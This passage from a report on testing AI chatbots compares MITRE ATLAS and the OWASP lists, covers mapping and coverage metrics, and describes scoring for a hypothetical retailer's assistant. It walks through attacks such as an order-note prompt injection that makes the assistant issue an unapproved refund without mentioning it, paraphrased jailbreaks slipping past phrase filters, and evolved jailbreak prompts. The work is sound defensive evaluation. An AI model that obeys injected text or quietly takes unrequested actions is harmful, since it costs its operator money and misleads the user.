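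Filtering out the 32 would exclude methods that attackers can still use. For example, a thief who steals a support worker's password may not need a clever prompt to attack the chatbot. The platform field also contains mistakes. One sub-technique, Web Session Cookie, covers using a stolen login cookie to reach chat histories, agents' control panels or customer support systems. Its only listed platform is Predictive AI, so a tester who filtered for generative and agentic techniques would miss it. Its link to the technique for stealing the cookie also leads to the wrong entry.

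The September 2025 release of ATLAS had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The number of techniques rose by about half in under a year, and MITRE added Lateral Movement as the sixteenth tactic in October 2025. Some of the growth comes from splitting existing entries. In July 2026, for example, MITRE divided AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques, according to whether the malicious content is in the tool's description, its code or its replies.

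ATLAS also contains mitigations, along with case studies that describe incidents or exercises and the techniques involved. The September 2025 release had 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new ones from a project that finished with the April 2026 update. Some of those may be among the 33, so adding the two figures could count them twice. The project's partners included Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Verizon.

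### What the maturity grades measure

MITRE gives each technique one of three maturity grades, based on the evidence that it works. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Of the 101 techniques, five are Feasible, 51 Demonstrated and 45 Realized.

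Splitting the grades by platform shows where the real incidents are:

| Techniques marked for | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise only | 0 | 15 | 17 |
| Generative or agentic AI, and nothing else | 2 | 25 | 7 |
| Other combinations | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| All techniques | 5 | 51 | 45 |

More than half of the conventional techniques have been used in a real incident, compared with about a fifth of those specific to generative and agentic AI. Age probably explains part of the difference, since criminals have been stealing passwords for decades and agents with refund tools are new. ATLAS classifies direct prompt injection as Realized, but classifies indirect prompt injection, the kind the retailer should worry about because it could arrive in an order note, as only Demonstrated.

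A tester can use these grades to decide what to test first when two techniques would do similar damage, or to persuade a sceptical manager that an attack isn't hypothetical. The grades don't rank techniques by danger, because a single incident is enough for Realized, however rare or harmless the attack usually is. The retailer's assistant may be highly vulnerable to a technique that nobody has yet used for theft.

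The grades aren't always consistent. MITRE grades Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, although the entry's references include a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. It also grades Extract LLM System Prompt as Feasible, but grades a nearly identical entry about discovering the system prompt as Demonstrated. It grades making an agent use its tools as only Demonstrated, although it grades destroying data that way as Realized. In each case, anyone who skipped the lower-graded entry would be ignoring evidence elsewhere in the same file.

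### What an outside tester can try

Much of ATLAS is out of reach of a tester with a chat window. Sorting the techniques by the access they need gives roughly four groups:

| What the adversary needs | Examples of techniques | Can the retailer's outside tester try them? |
|---|---|---|
| The chat, or a place to leave text that the assistant will read | LLM Jailbreak, LLM Data Leakage, Extract LLM System Prompt, Cost Harvesting | Yes |
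| Public information and ordinary web access | Search Victim-Owned Websites, Active Scanning, Exploit Public-Facing Application | Yes, but usually with other tools |
| The adversary's own equipment and accounts | Acquire Infrastructure, Obtain Capabilities, Generate Deepfakes | There is little on the target to test |
| Training data, suppliers, host machines or stolen logins | Training Data Poisoning, AI Supply Chain Compromise, OS Credential Dumping | No |

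About a third of the 101 techniques belong in the first row. The exact number depends on the target, because poisoning an agent's memory, for example, requires an agent with memory. It also depends on what the operator lets outsiders do, since a tester can try AI Agent Tool Poisoning only where they may connect their own tools.

Some techniques could be split between rows. An outsider can add text to the retailer's order notes but not to its help pages, so the tester can try RAG Poisoning (planting content that a retrieval system will later find) only through the order notes. Cost Harvesting (running up the victim's bill for AI services) is easy to try from a chat window, but a successful test costs the retailer money, so the tester should agree a limit with the retailer first.

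The techniques in the last row can still affect what the tester sees. If someone had tampered with the model before the retailer rented it, the tester would be testing the tampered version. But as MITRE notes, a manipulated model may behave normally except for selected inputs or conditions. A few hundred ordinary probes would be unlikely to trigger the abnormal behavior, so this risk needs checks on the supplier.

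ATLAS describes attacks but does not supply tests for them, though MITRE has started developing some. Cunningham and Dotter describe code for emulating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Users can choose which model to run it with, which should make it useful for model-agnostic testing. MITRE planned to release an initial version publicly and connect it to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers.

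### The ten risks on the 2026 OWASP list

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 came out on 3 August, replacing the 2025 edition. It is intended for developers, architects and security teams, and includes attack scenarios and mitigations for each risk. The examples in this table come from the retailer's assistant.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it could mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
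| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | An order note changes what the assistant does |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | One customer sees another's address |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | The refund tool pays any amount without approval |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | A software component from outside contains malicious code |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the examples used to train the model |
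| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | A few users run up an enormous bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant gives the wrong returns period |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | The assistant reveals the system prompt or a tool's description |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | The search behind retrieval returns notes from the wrong customer's order |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | The website runs code that appears in an answer |

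Published versions of this order differ. Cyber Security News puts Misinformation eighth, Hidden Context Exposure ninth and Unbounded Consumption tenth. The order above matches the ones in SC Media and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and is consistent with Infosecurity Magazine's account of the changes, which reproduces OWASP's own chart of how the ranks moved. A test report that cites "LLM08" without the edition and the name of the risk is therefore hard to interpret. In the 2025 edition, LLM08 was Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

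Hidden Context Exposure, formerly System Prompt Leakage, is broader than the entry it replaced. According to Cyber Security News, it covers policy logic, tool descriptions and guardrails as well as system prompts. The wider scope suits the retailer, because a thief would probably find the refund tool's parameters more useful than a paragraph about the assistant's tone.

A risk can also fall in rank without becoming less serious. Improper Output Handling dropped five places to tenth, but if the retailer's website runs code from the assistant's answers, that may be the worst flaw in the system. The list ranks risks across all applications, and the order can be very different for an individual application.

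### Votes, incidents and the puzzle of prompt injection

For the first time, OWASP used recorded incidents to help rank the risks. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the community vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) puts the total number of those incidents at 7,714, while Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* puts it at 6,639. Both are correct. Respan explains that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents, but 1,075 of them (about 14%) had too little detail to sort by risk, which left 6,639. The smaller total is the right one for discussing the ranking.

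A weight of 25% limits how much the record can change. For illustration, suppose that the vote $V$ and the incident record $I$ each give a risk a score from 0 to 1, and its final score is

$$S = 0.75\,V + 0.25\,I$$

A risk with the highest possible vote score and no recorded incidents would score 0.75. A risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds to overtake it. Incident data can therefore settle close votes and move risks in the middle of the list, but it can't displace a top risk that has a large lead in the vote.

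According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP found that prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP says companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the incident count understates the risk.

That explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overestimating the risk. The way databases record incidents may also lower the count. If an injected instruction makes a chatbot reveal customers' addresses, the company will know that the addresses leaked but may never find out why. Someone classifying the report would then reasonably choose Sensitive Information Disclosure. Vulnerability databases also mostly list flaws in widely used software, so the retailer's badly configured chatbot would be unlikely to appear in one.

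The competitions described earlier are a better reason to take prompt injection seriously than either the vote or the count, because they show that the weakness is real, even if criminals rarely exploit it. But they can't show how often criminals will try. A retailer deciding how much to spend on defences needs both kinds of evidence, and OWASP's figures show that there is still little evidence of how often attacks happen.

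By contrast, OWASP found misinformation among the most common risks in the incident record, but it ranks only seventh in the final list. Voters may have considered it less serious, or more a matter of safety than of security.

Experts' views matched the incidents more closely for other risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for Sensitive Information Disclosure. In OWASP's September announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the match was clearest for Excessive Agency.

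Zenity backs the OWASP project and worked with MITRE on the agent techniques in the September 2025 ATLAS release. It is one of many companies in this field that help write the catalogues. Their involvement brings in specialist knowledge efficiently, but agreement between ATLAS and OWASP is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent groups would be.

### The agentic list and the AI Testing Guide

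OWASP has a separate list for agents, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates to 9 December 2025. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications has 2026 in its full title despite that date. Its ten entries are:

1. Agent Goal Hijack
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected Code Execution
6. Memory and Context Poisoning
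7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
8. Cascading Failures
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
10. Rogue Agents

According to Superblocks, the LLM list covers a model inside an application, and OWASP moves a risk to the agentic list once the model has tools, memory and the power to cause consequences by itself. The retailer's assistant doesn't fit neatly on either list because it mostly answers questions but can also issue refunds. Excessive Agency, the third entry on the LLM list, makes the boundary even less clear because it covers what a model can do with its tools.

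The retailer should use both lists. The agentic list splits some of the assistant's problems into narrower categories. An order note that changes the assistant's goal is Agent Goal Hijack, a refund outside the returns period is Tool Misuse, and a request that succeeds with another customer's permissions is Identity and Privilege Abuse. The retailer can leave out Insecure Inter-Agent Communication until it adds a second agent that communicates with the first.

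Neither list explains how to run a test. OWASP's AI Testing Guide, from November 2025, is closer to a manual. It groups its tests into those of the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. (It is separate from OWASP's *AI security testing*, quoted earlier, and from the red teaming manual.) An outsider can attempt many of the application tests, including those for direct and indirect prompt injection. The data and infrastructure tests generally need the owner's help.

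The Top 10 lists help the retailer decide which weaknesses to worry about, ATLAS helps a tester think through an attacker's route, and the Testing Guide helps with the test procedure. A vendor's claim to "follow OWASP" could refer to any of OWASP's documents, so a buyer should ask which one.

### What the catalogues leave out

In December 2025, Cisco published a rival, the Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, arguing that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem. Cisco's framework combines security with safety and covers a system's whole life. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

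The criticism is still largely right. CodeWall's agent got into McKinsey's Lilli platform through conventional web flaws. ATLAS covers such attacks under Exploit Public-Facing Application. The LLM Top 10 has no obvious category for these flaws, because OWASP covers them in its older list for web applications. A company that tested only the ten LLM risks could have missed them.

ATLAS, by contrast, doesn't cover accidents well. Its entries begin with an adversary, so an assistant that invents a returns policy without anyone's encouragement doesn't fit naturally. Ordinary dishonesty also fits poorly, because a customer who lies about a broken mug to get a refund isn't necessarily using an AI technique, even if the assistant decides the claim. MITRE's separate catalogue of fraudsters' methods, the Fight Fraud Framework, may suit that case better.

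New attacks also take time to appear in these catalogues. On 3 November 2025, Microsoft described malware that received commands through an OpenAI API, so its traffic looked like normal use of an AI service. MITRE's entry for the technique is dated 24 December, about seven weeks later. That is fairly quick for a public catalogue, but an attacker could have copied the technique the day Microsoft described it.

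Defenders of ATLAS can reply that MITRE now updates it monthly, accepts outside contributions and publishes rapid reports on major incidents, such as the OpenClaw investigation. The OWASP lists can be defended on the grounds that a list of ten has to leave some risks out to raise awareness of the most important ones. CyberSaint adds that neither of OWASP's Top 10 lists is a compliance framework.

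These replies are good answers to the complaint that the catalogues are incomplete, but they are much less help to a buyer whose vendor treats a catalogue as a list of everything worth testing. Regular updates can also leave that buyer with an outdated test report. A vendor that truthfully claimed in September 2025 to have tested every ATLAS technique would have tested 66, and the July 2026 version has 35 more.

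## How tests are mapped to categories, and what coverage means

When a vendor reports that it tested all ten OWASP risks, someone has matched each test to an entry on the list, a step testers call mapping. Mapping takes only a few minutes per test, but it determines what appears in the summary chart at the front of the report, which may be the only part a busy manager reads.

### From an attack to its labels

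Microsoft's AI red team has published a useful scheme for this, based on tests of more than 100 of the company's products. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, call it an ontology, meaning a fixed set of parts for describing any attack:

- the system under test
- the actor, meaning the person the testers imitate
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, which are the stages of the attack, the methods used and the exact steps to reproduce it
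- the weakness that made the attack possible
- the impact, or the harm that followed

The team adds ATLAS or ATT&CK labels to the tactics and techniques "whenever possible", so it can record an attack without a label. To use the ontology as a procedure, a tester describes the attacker's goal, the method, the weakness and the impact in ordinary words before looking for labels. A tester who opens the catalogue first may describe the attack to fit an entry.

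In one of the team's examples, an assistant summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction, and the assistant adds a malicious link to its summary. The method is indirect prompt injection, and the weakness is that models struggle to separate instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. The harm is therefore hard to infer from a label for the method. On the retailer's assistant, the same method could produce a refund or a remark about the weather.

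Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend planning tests by starting with the impact and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it, because this is more likely to uncover real risks. The retailer might start with "someone gets money they aren't owed" and list the ways that could happen. If it started with the catalogue, it would probably write a test or two for every entry, including the ones that hardly matter to a shop.

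The actor in this scheme can also be an ordinary user who runs into a fault by accident. Such a finding has a weakness and an impact but may not match any ATLAS technique.

Even this team's labels are not entirely consistent. In one case study, the testers placed harmful instructions as text on top of an image, and a model that usually refused such requests as text prompts often complied. They call this a jailbreak in the heading but give it the ATLAS label LLM Prompt Injection. In another, they persuaded a model to help with an automated scam and labeled the attack LLM Jailbreak. They attribute both results to insufficient safety training. Either label is defensible for the image attack, but a reader would count one jailbreak from the labels and two from the descriptions.

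### One finding, labelled in full

Suppose a tester buys an £8 mug from the retailer and uses the delivery notes box to leave an instruction to refund the order. The tester then opens the chat and asks when the parcel will arrive. The assistant reads the note, runs the refund tool and gives a delivery date without mentioning the refund. The £8 reaches the tester's card, and the mug arrives the next day. The attack works in three of ten attempts.

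| Part | What the tester records | Labels that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the money back and keep the goods | None |
| Actor | Any customer who can place an order | None |
| Method | Leave an instruction in an order note, then ask an ordinary question | ATLAS: Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; LLM Prompt Injection (indirect); AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Weakness | The assistant obeys text in notes, and the refund tool needs no approval | OWASP LLM Top 10 2026: Prompt Injection; Excessive Agency. OWASP agentic list: Agent Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
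| Impact | The retailer loses the price of an order each time | ATLAS: Financial Harm |
| Evidence | Refunds on the bank statement, 3 of 10 attempts | None |

All eight labels fit, and a ninth arguably does too. The customer has no authority to issue refunds and used the assistant's, which sounds like Identity and Privilege Abuse on the agentic list. Competent testers could disagree about whether that ninth label applies.

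Keeping several labels helps because they lead to different repairs. If the retailer stopped the assistant from obeying order notes, the refund tool would still need no approval, and a customer could try to talk the assistant into a refund in the chat. If the retailer required approval instead, the assistant would still obey instructions in notes, but it couldn't issue a refund until a person agreed. The retailer should still count this as one finding, because adding up the labels would report eight flaws instead of one.

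Without its edition year, the label "LLM06" beside the refund tool would be as ambiguous as "LLM08", because it means Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. A chart of the retailer's "LLM06" results over both years would compare two unrelated risks. The mistake is easy to miss because LLM01 and LLM02 mean the same thing in both editions.

### Who assigns the labels

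Many testers don't choose labels themselves because their tool assigns them. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* page sorts the tool's plugins under the 16 ATLAS tactics. Each plugin generates tests for one kind of weakness. The page lists checks for 15 tactics and marks the other, AI Model Access, as a coverage gap, but it later says that the full set tests a system against all ATLAS tactics.

Some of the matches are loose. The plugin for indirect prompt injection appears under Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration, so one kind of test can count toward three tactics. Under Resource Development, promptfoo checks whether the target will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons. In ATLAS, that tactic covers adversaries preparing their own tools and accounts. The promptfoo checks are reasonable safety tests, but they don't measure how well prepared a thief is to attack the retailer.

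BlackIce is a package of 14 open-source tools, including garak, PyRIT and promptfoo, assembled at the data company Databricks. In *BLACKICE*, Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025) map six of the package's capabilities to ATLAS techniques rather than tactics, and describe the coverage as comprehensive across areas such as prompt injection and data leakage. Their table names nine different techniques, about 14% of the 66 in the September 2025 release of ATLAS. That comparison is a little unfair, because ATLAS includes techniques such as phishing that an AI testing kit wouldn't be expected to cover. But one of the six capabilities is scanning model files for malicious code, which the retailer's outside tester can't do without the files.

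A much larger mapping, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from September 2026, connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and the EU AI Act. A compliance officer who learns that the refund tool has too much power can look up which controls apply instead of searching 25 documents. The 2026 LLM list also has its own expanded mappings, which OWASP says include ATLAS, the agentic list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses.

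The crosswalk links vulnerabilities to controls but doesn't test anything. If a vendor runs one weak test for Excessive Agency, the crosswalk can connect that test to many frameworks, and the compliance section of the report will look impressive even though the retailer paid for only that test.

| Mapping | What gets a label | Labels used | Who assigned them | Agreement measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
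| Promptfoo | Test plugins | 16 ATLAS tactics | The tool's maker | None reported |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Six capabilities | Nine ATLAS techniques and Databricks' own framework | The kit's authors | None reported |
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | 51 vulnerabilities | Controls in 25 frameworks | OWASP's project | None mentioned in its description |

The people who assigned these labels know the material well, so their choices deserve some trust, but without a measure of agreement, a buyer can't tell whether an outsider would have chosen the same labels. The question has come up before with ATT&CK. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* examined rules from Carbon Black, Splunk, Elastic and the crowdsourced Sigma project, partly to learn whether products that detect the same behaviour map it to the same techniques.

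Measuring agreement is cheap. Two people label the same findings separately, and a statistic called kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of findings on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two testers sort 100 findings into "prompt injection" and "something else". Each puts 85 under prompt injection, and they agree on 88 findings. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on $0.85^2+0.15^2$, or about 75%, so kappa is only 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement.

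According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, a sample of 20 to 30 items labeled by a language model is enough if it includes rare categories as well as common ones. The estimate from so few items will be rough, but better than nothing. Models can also invent categories, so the article recommends checking automatically that each label exists.

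### Four meanings of "coverage"

Security teams had trouble with the word "coverage" before they began testing AI. Many use a heatmap to show how much of ATT&CK they can detect, with a green square for each covered technique. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) questions what a green square shows, since a detection rule may carry a technique's label without reliably detecting it, or may detect only one of several ways to carry it out. Feffer proposes measuring the range of methods detected separately from the quality of detection. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the part of MITRE that published Feffer's article, concluded from a case study of 144 detection rules that labels alone don't reveal depth or quality.

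A test report can use "coverage" in at least four senses:

| Sense | What it asks | What a full score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Category touched | Did at least one test have this category's label? | The only test was a weak one |
| Technique exercised | Did a test use this method on the target? | The tester tried the method in one form |
| Variants tried | How many different forms of the method did the tester send? | Every form went through the same entry point |
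| System parts reached | Did a test involve this data source, tool or filter? | The attack that got there was feeble |

Each coverage percentage needs a total to divide by. For categories, the total is the ten that OWASP lists. The total for techniques keeps changing. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single ATLAS project. Variants have no fixed total because a request can take endless forms, so a report should give the number of variants and explain how the tester produced them. The system's owner can list its parts, but an outside tester can list only the parts they have found.

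Suppose a vendor runs 400 tests on the retailer's assistant and reports that it covered "10 out of 10 OWASP categories". The tests break down like this:

| 2026 category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 340 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 20 |
| Misinformation | 12 |
| Excessive Agency | 10 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 8 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 5 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 2 |
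| Supply Chain | 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 1 |

The vendor's claim is true in the first sense. To see how uneven the tests are, let $p_i$ be the share of tests in category $i$ and calculate the effective number of categories:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

This would be 10 if the tests were spread evenly and 1 if they all fell into one category. Here it is about 1.4.

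The other senses of coverage show gaps in the testing. The 340 injection tests are 17 requests in 20 wordings each, and the vendor typed all of them into the chat. No test used an order note, so the vendor never tested indirect injection. The retailer had also turned off the refund tool on its test site to avoid losing money, so the ten Excessive Agency tests could involve only the order-lookup tool. If the retailer lists six parts (the chat, help pages, order notes, lookup tool, refund tool and guardrails), the tests reached four but missed the order notes and the refund tool, and the £8 mug refund depends on both.

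Putting most of the tests in one category may be sensible, given how often prompt injection works. But the vendor could have moved 100 of the 340 tests to order notes, with the refund tool turned on and refunds limited to a penny. The score would still have been 10 out of 10, and the suite would have had a good chance of finding the flaw.

*AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point with the example of a bank testing its physical security. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors, but carrying them may arouse suspicion when a tester tries to deceive the staff. The choice of tools affects which tests are possible, and if the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the results can give it a false sense of security. For the retailer, choosing a tool that only types into the chat rules out the order-note test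 before anyone has made a plan.

### "Every category was tested, so the risks are covered"

A vendor could make this argument in good faith. It depends on several premises, and two 2026 studies that used the 2025 OWASP list help to check them.

The OWASP list doesn't contain every risk that matters. For example, the flaws that let CodeWall's agent into McKinsey's Lilli platform had no obvious place among its ten categories.

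**A tester can reach every category.** Jannawar (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a University of Washington thesis, built a library of 279 attack prompts from hacking contests, an industry red-teaming competition and published research. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, used 17 probes to find out which defences deal with which risks. Both studies list the categories they could test:

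| 2025 category | Maiorano | Jannawar |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 6 probes | 85 prompts |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 3 probes | 52 prompts |
| LLM03 Supply Chain | Not tested | Not testable |
| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | Not tested | Not testable |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | Not tested | 112 prompts |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | 3 probes | Indirect signs only |
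| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | 2 probes | 75 prompts, shared with LLM01 |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Not tested | Indirect signs only |
| LLM09 Misinformation | Not tested | 30 prompts |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | 3 probes | A separate rate-limit test |

Jannawar argues that no black-box prompt test can detect supply chain or poisoning risks, because they arise in the model's components and training. The vendor's single Supply Chain test must therefore have been something like asking the assistant about its suppliers. To detect a poisoned model, OWASP instead recommends checking its performance on inputs with known correct outputs.

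**Each test has the right label.** The two studies disagree most about Improper Output Handling. Maiorano leaves it out because the flaw is in the software that receives the model's answer. Jannawar gives it more prompts than any other category, including requests for harmful content and attempts to retrieve restricted documents. Maiorano's reading is closer to OWASP's definition of the category. With Jannawar's labels, a report could show Improper Output Handling as the retailer's best-tested risk even though nobody had checked whether the website runs code from the assistant's answers.

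Jannawar also excluded prompts that didn't map clearly to a category. This simplifies the totals but may remove attacks that combine several weaknesses, as the mug refund does. Human reviewers agreed with the thesis's automated judge on 94.5% of 91 responses, but they were judging whether each attack had succeeded, so the figure doesn't measure whether the category labels were right.

Labelling errors can be hard to notice. An early version of Maiorano's software put every Sensitive Information Disclosure finding under System Prompt Leakage. Correcting the error moved findings between categories but left the total unchanged, so nobody could have detected it from the total alone.

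**The tests represent what attackers would try.** Maiorano set up four mock chat services with different defences and counted the findings on each:

| Defences | Prompt injection findings | All findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 40 |
| A filter that refuses suspicious phrases | 0 | 25 |
| Limits on usage | 0 | 6 |
| Both, plus a login for tools and removal of private data | 0 | 0 |

The phrase filter's zero for prompt injection in the table came largely from the choice of six probes. Maiorano also tried a larger set of 60 attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase each one five times. The filter blocked only four of the 20 prompt injection attacks in their original wording (20%) and five of the 100 paraphrases (5%). For System Prompt Leakage, it blocked two of eight originals and none of the 40 paraphrases. Paraphrasing made the results worse, but most of the attacks got past the filter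 even in their original wording.

The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure runs from 8% to 42%. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they kept their purpose. The filter was crude, with eight fixed patterns, and the mock services contained no language model. These results are poor evidence about commercial guardrails, but they do show that a zero in a category can depend on which tests someone picked.

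Maiorano also put the full defences in front of a real Gemini model and got the same blocking rates as with the filter alone. Maiorano concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. However, the test counted only one fixed refusal sentence or an error code as a block, so it may have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

In addition to the stored prompts, Jannawar uses an evolutionary attack. The software starts with ten jailbreaks, scores the target's replies from 0 to 1, keeps the best prompts and has GPT-4o rewrite them for the next round. The attack reached its success threshold of 0.85 against all three test assistants in the thesis: the basic one in round three, one with retrieval in round four and one with stricter instructions in round five.

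The stored prompts had already worked on all three assistants, including 34 clear successes against the one with stricter instructions. These results therefore don't support the thesis's claim that evolved prompts can defeat targets that resist the whole library. The thesis mentions other targets that resisted every stored prompt but gives no separate figures for them. With one run per assistant, the experiment is evidence that adaptive attacks can work, but it doesn't show how much they add.

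The thesis's overall success rates also have a coverage problem, because they are calculated over all 279 prompts although it didn't run the 82 retrieval prompts on the first two assistants. If only the 197 applicable prompts are counted, the rate rises from 39.8% to 56% for the basic assistant and from 13.6% to 19% for the stricter one. For the assistant with retrieval, the outcomes in the results table add up to only 99 prompts, so it is unclear what the reported 20.1% measures.

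**A clean result is meaningful only if the attacks reached the part they were meant to test.** Maiorano's table shows no injection findings for the service with usage limits, even though that service had no defence against prompt injection. The service rejected everything above five requests a second, and the scanner was sending messages faster than that. When Maiorano sent the 60 attacks slowly enough, the service blocked none of them. A report based on the fast run would have missed a weakness that a slower attacker could easily exploit.

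The argument also requires a scorer that recognises a successful attack. And it relies on using "covered" to mean first "we ran a test" and then "you are protected".

### Why mapping is still worth doing

Most of these problems come from reducing a map to one score. The map is still useful, partly because it gives people a shared vocabulary. If the retailer's tester reports an indirect prompt injection and names the ATLAS technique, the model supplier can look up what that means. Without the label, the supplier might read "the bot did something odd with a delivery note" as a report of an ordinary bug.

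Mapping also makes gaps visible. The table shows that only one of the 400 prompts concerned Improper Output Handling, which would be hard to notice in a list. Promptfoo's coverage gap for AI Model Access is helpful for the same reason, because users can see that they need to look elsewhere for those tests. Labels can also show what a defence does. In Maiorano's experiment, the phrase filter reduced the total from 40 findings to 25, and the categories show that it removed every prompt injection and System Prompt Leakage finding but none of the others.

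The third benefit is that the retailer can compare two vendors' reports, or this year's report with last year's, if both use the same edition and count in the same way. To make this possible, each report needs to list the number of tests, the methods used and the parts of the system reached for every category, with "not tested" as a possible result. The vendor's entry for Excessive Agency would then read "ten tests, order-lookup tool only, refund tool not tested", and the retailer would know what to ask for next.

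The OWASP GenAI Security Project's guide for buyers, *OWASP Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, separates simple systems, such as chatbots with retrieval, from advanced ones, such as agents that use tools. The retailer's assistant looks like a simple system, but it has a refund tool, so the retailer should apply at least some of the advanced criteria.

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, from February 2026, describes the warning signs in OWASP's guide. They include vague claims of complete coverage or one-click testing, stock jailbreaks presented as original work, and tests that check only what the model writes and ignore what its tools do. Good vendors run custom tests that find new problems, can reproduce attacks that take several messages, and have a person verify serious findings. They also explain how they calculate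 severity and connect each technical failure to its effect on the business.

Some of the guide's criteria would have helped with the 400 tests. Under the guide, vendors should provide a safe environment for testing destructive tool calls, so the retailer would have had no reason to turn off the refund tool. The criteria also include measures such as the rate of unsafe tool calls, which "10 out of 10" doesn't provide. Buyers should also ask what happens to their data, including whether the vendor passes it to an outside model provider.

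A vendor could follow much of this guidance and not think of testing the delivery notes box. Before signing a contract, the retailer could describe the mug refund to each bidder and ask which of the bidder's tests would have found it.

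## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A vendor whose tests include the mug refund attack could still fail to detect that it succeeded. The assistant answered a question about delivery and never mentioned money, so a tool that checks only the chat would record the reply as helpful. Every success rate in a test report depends on the scorer that decides whether each attack succeeded.

### What counts as a finding

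A finding is a result in which the system broke a rule, the breach harmed an asset, and the tester can reproduce it. The mug refund meets all three conditions because customers may not refund their own orders, the retailer lost £8, and the attack worked in three of ten attempts. If the assistant answers a refund request with a poem about parcels, that is only a strange output. The weather remark from the earlier order-note test falls between a strange output and a finding, because it harmed no asset but gives the tester a good reason to try for a refund next.

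The tester needs to write down what counts as a successful attack before testing. Suppose the assistant refunds a mug two days after the returns period ends. If the shop's staff routinely allow a few days' grace, the assistant broke no rule, but a tester who decides what counts afterwards may be tempted to call the refund a success.

OpenAI (2026) set similar conditions in March for a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting safety problems. An injection that hijacks a user's agent must cause a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and it must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language don't qualify. The 50% threshold helps a company sort through reports from the public, but it would exclude the mug refund, which fails seven times in ten, even though a thief can order another mug and try again.

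*The Great Pretender* (2026) discusses a stricter standard, under which an attack counts as successful only if all $k$ attempts work. If each attempt at the mug refund has a 30% chance of success, all five of five attempts would succeed only 0.2% of the time, but at least one would succeed 83% of the time. The strict standard measures how reliable an attack is, while the lenient one measures what an attacker can achieve by retrying. Readers can work out both figures if the report gives the underlying count, here three successes in ten attempts.

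### Five kinds of scorer

| Scorer | How it decides | Access it needs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted secret string | Searches the reply for an invented string | Black-box if a customer account can hold the string; the owner's help to put it in the system prompt | Misses a translation or paraphrase |
| Check on tool calls or system state | Looks for the refund in a log or database | Usually the owner's help, though testers can check their own accounts | Misses harm that nobody wrote a check for |
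| Trained classifier | Compares the reply with patterns learned from labelled examples | Black-box | Flags harmless text that resembles harmful text |
| Language-model judge | Reads the exchange and a written description of success | Black-box | Gives too much weight to a polite refusal |
| Person | Reads the exchange, and sometimes the logs | Black-box for the chat alone | Works slowly and can't see hidden actions |

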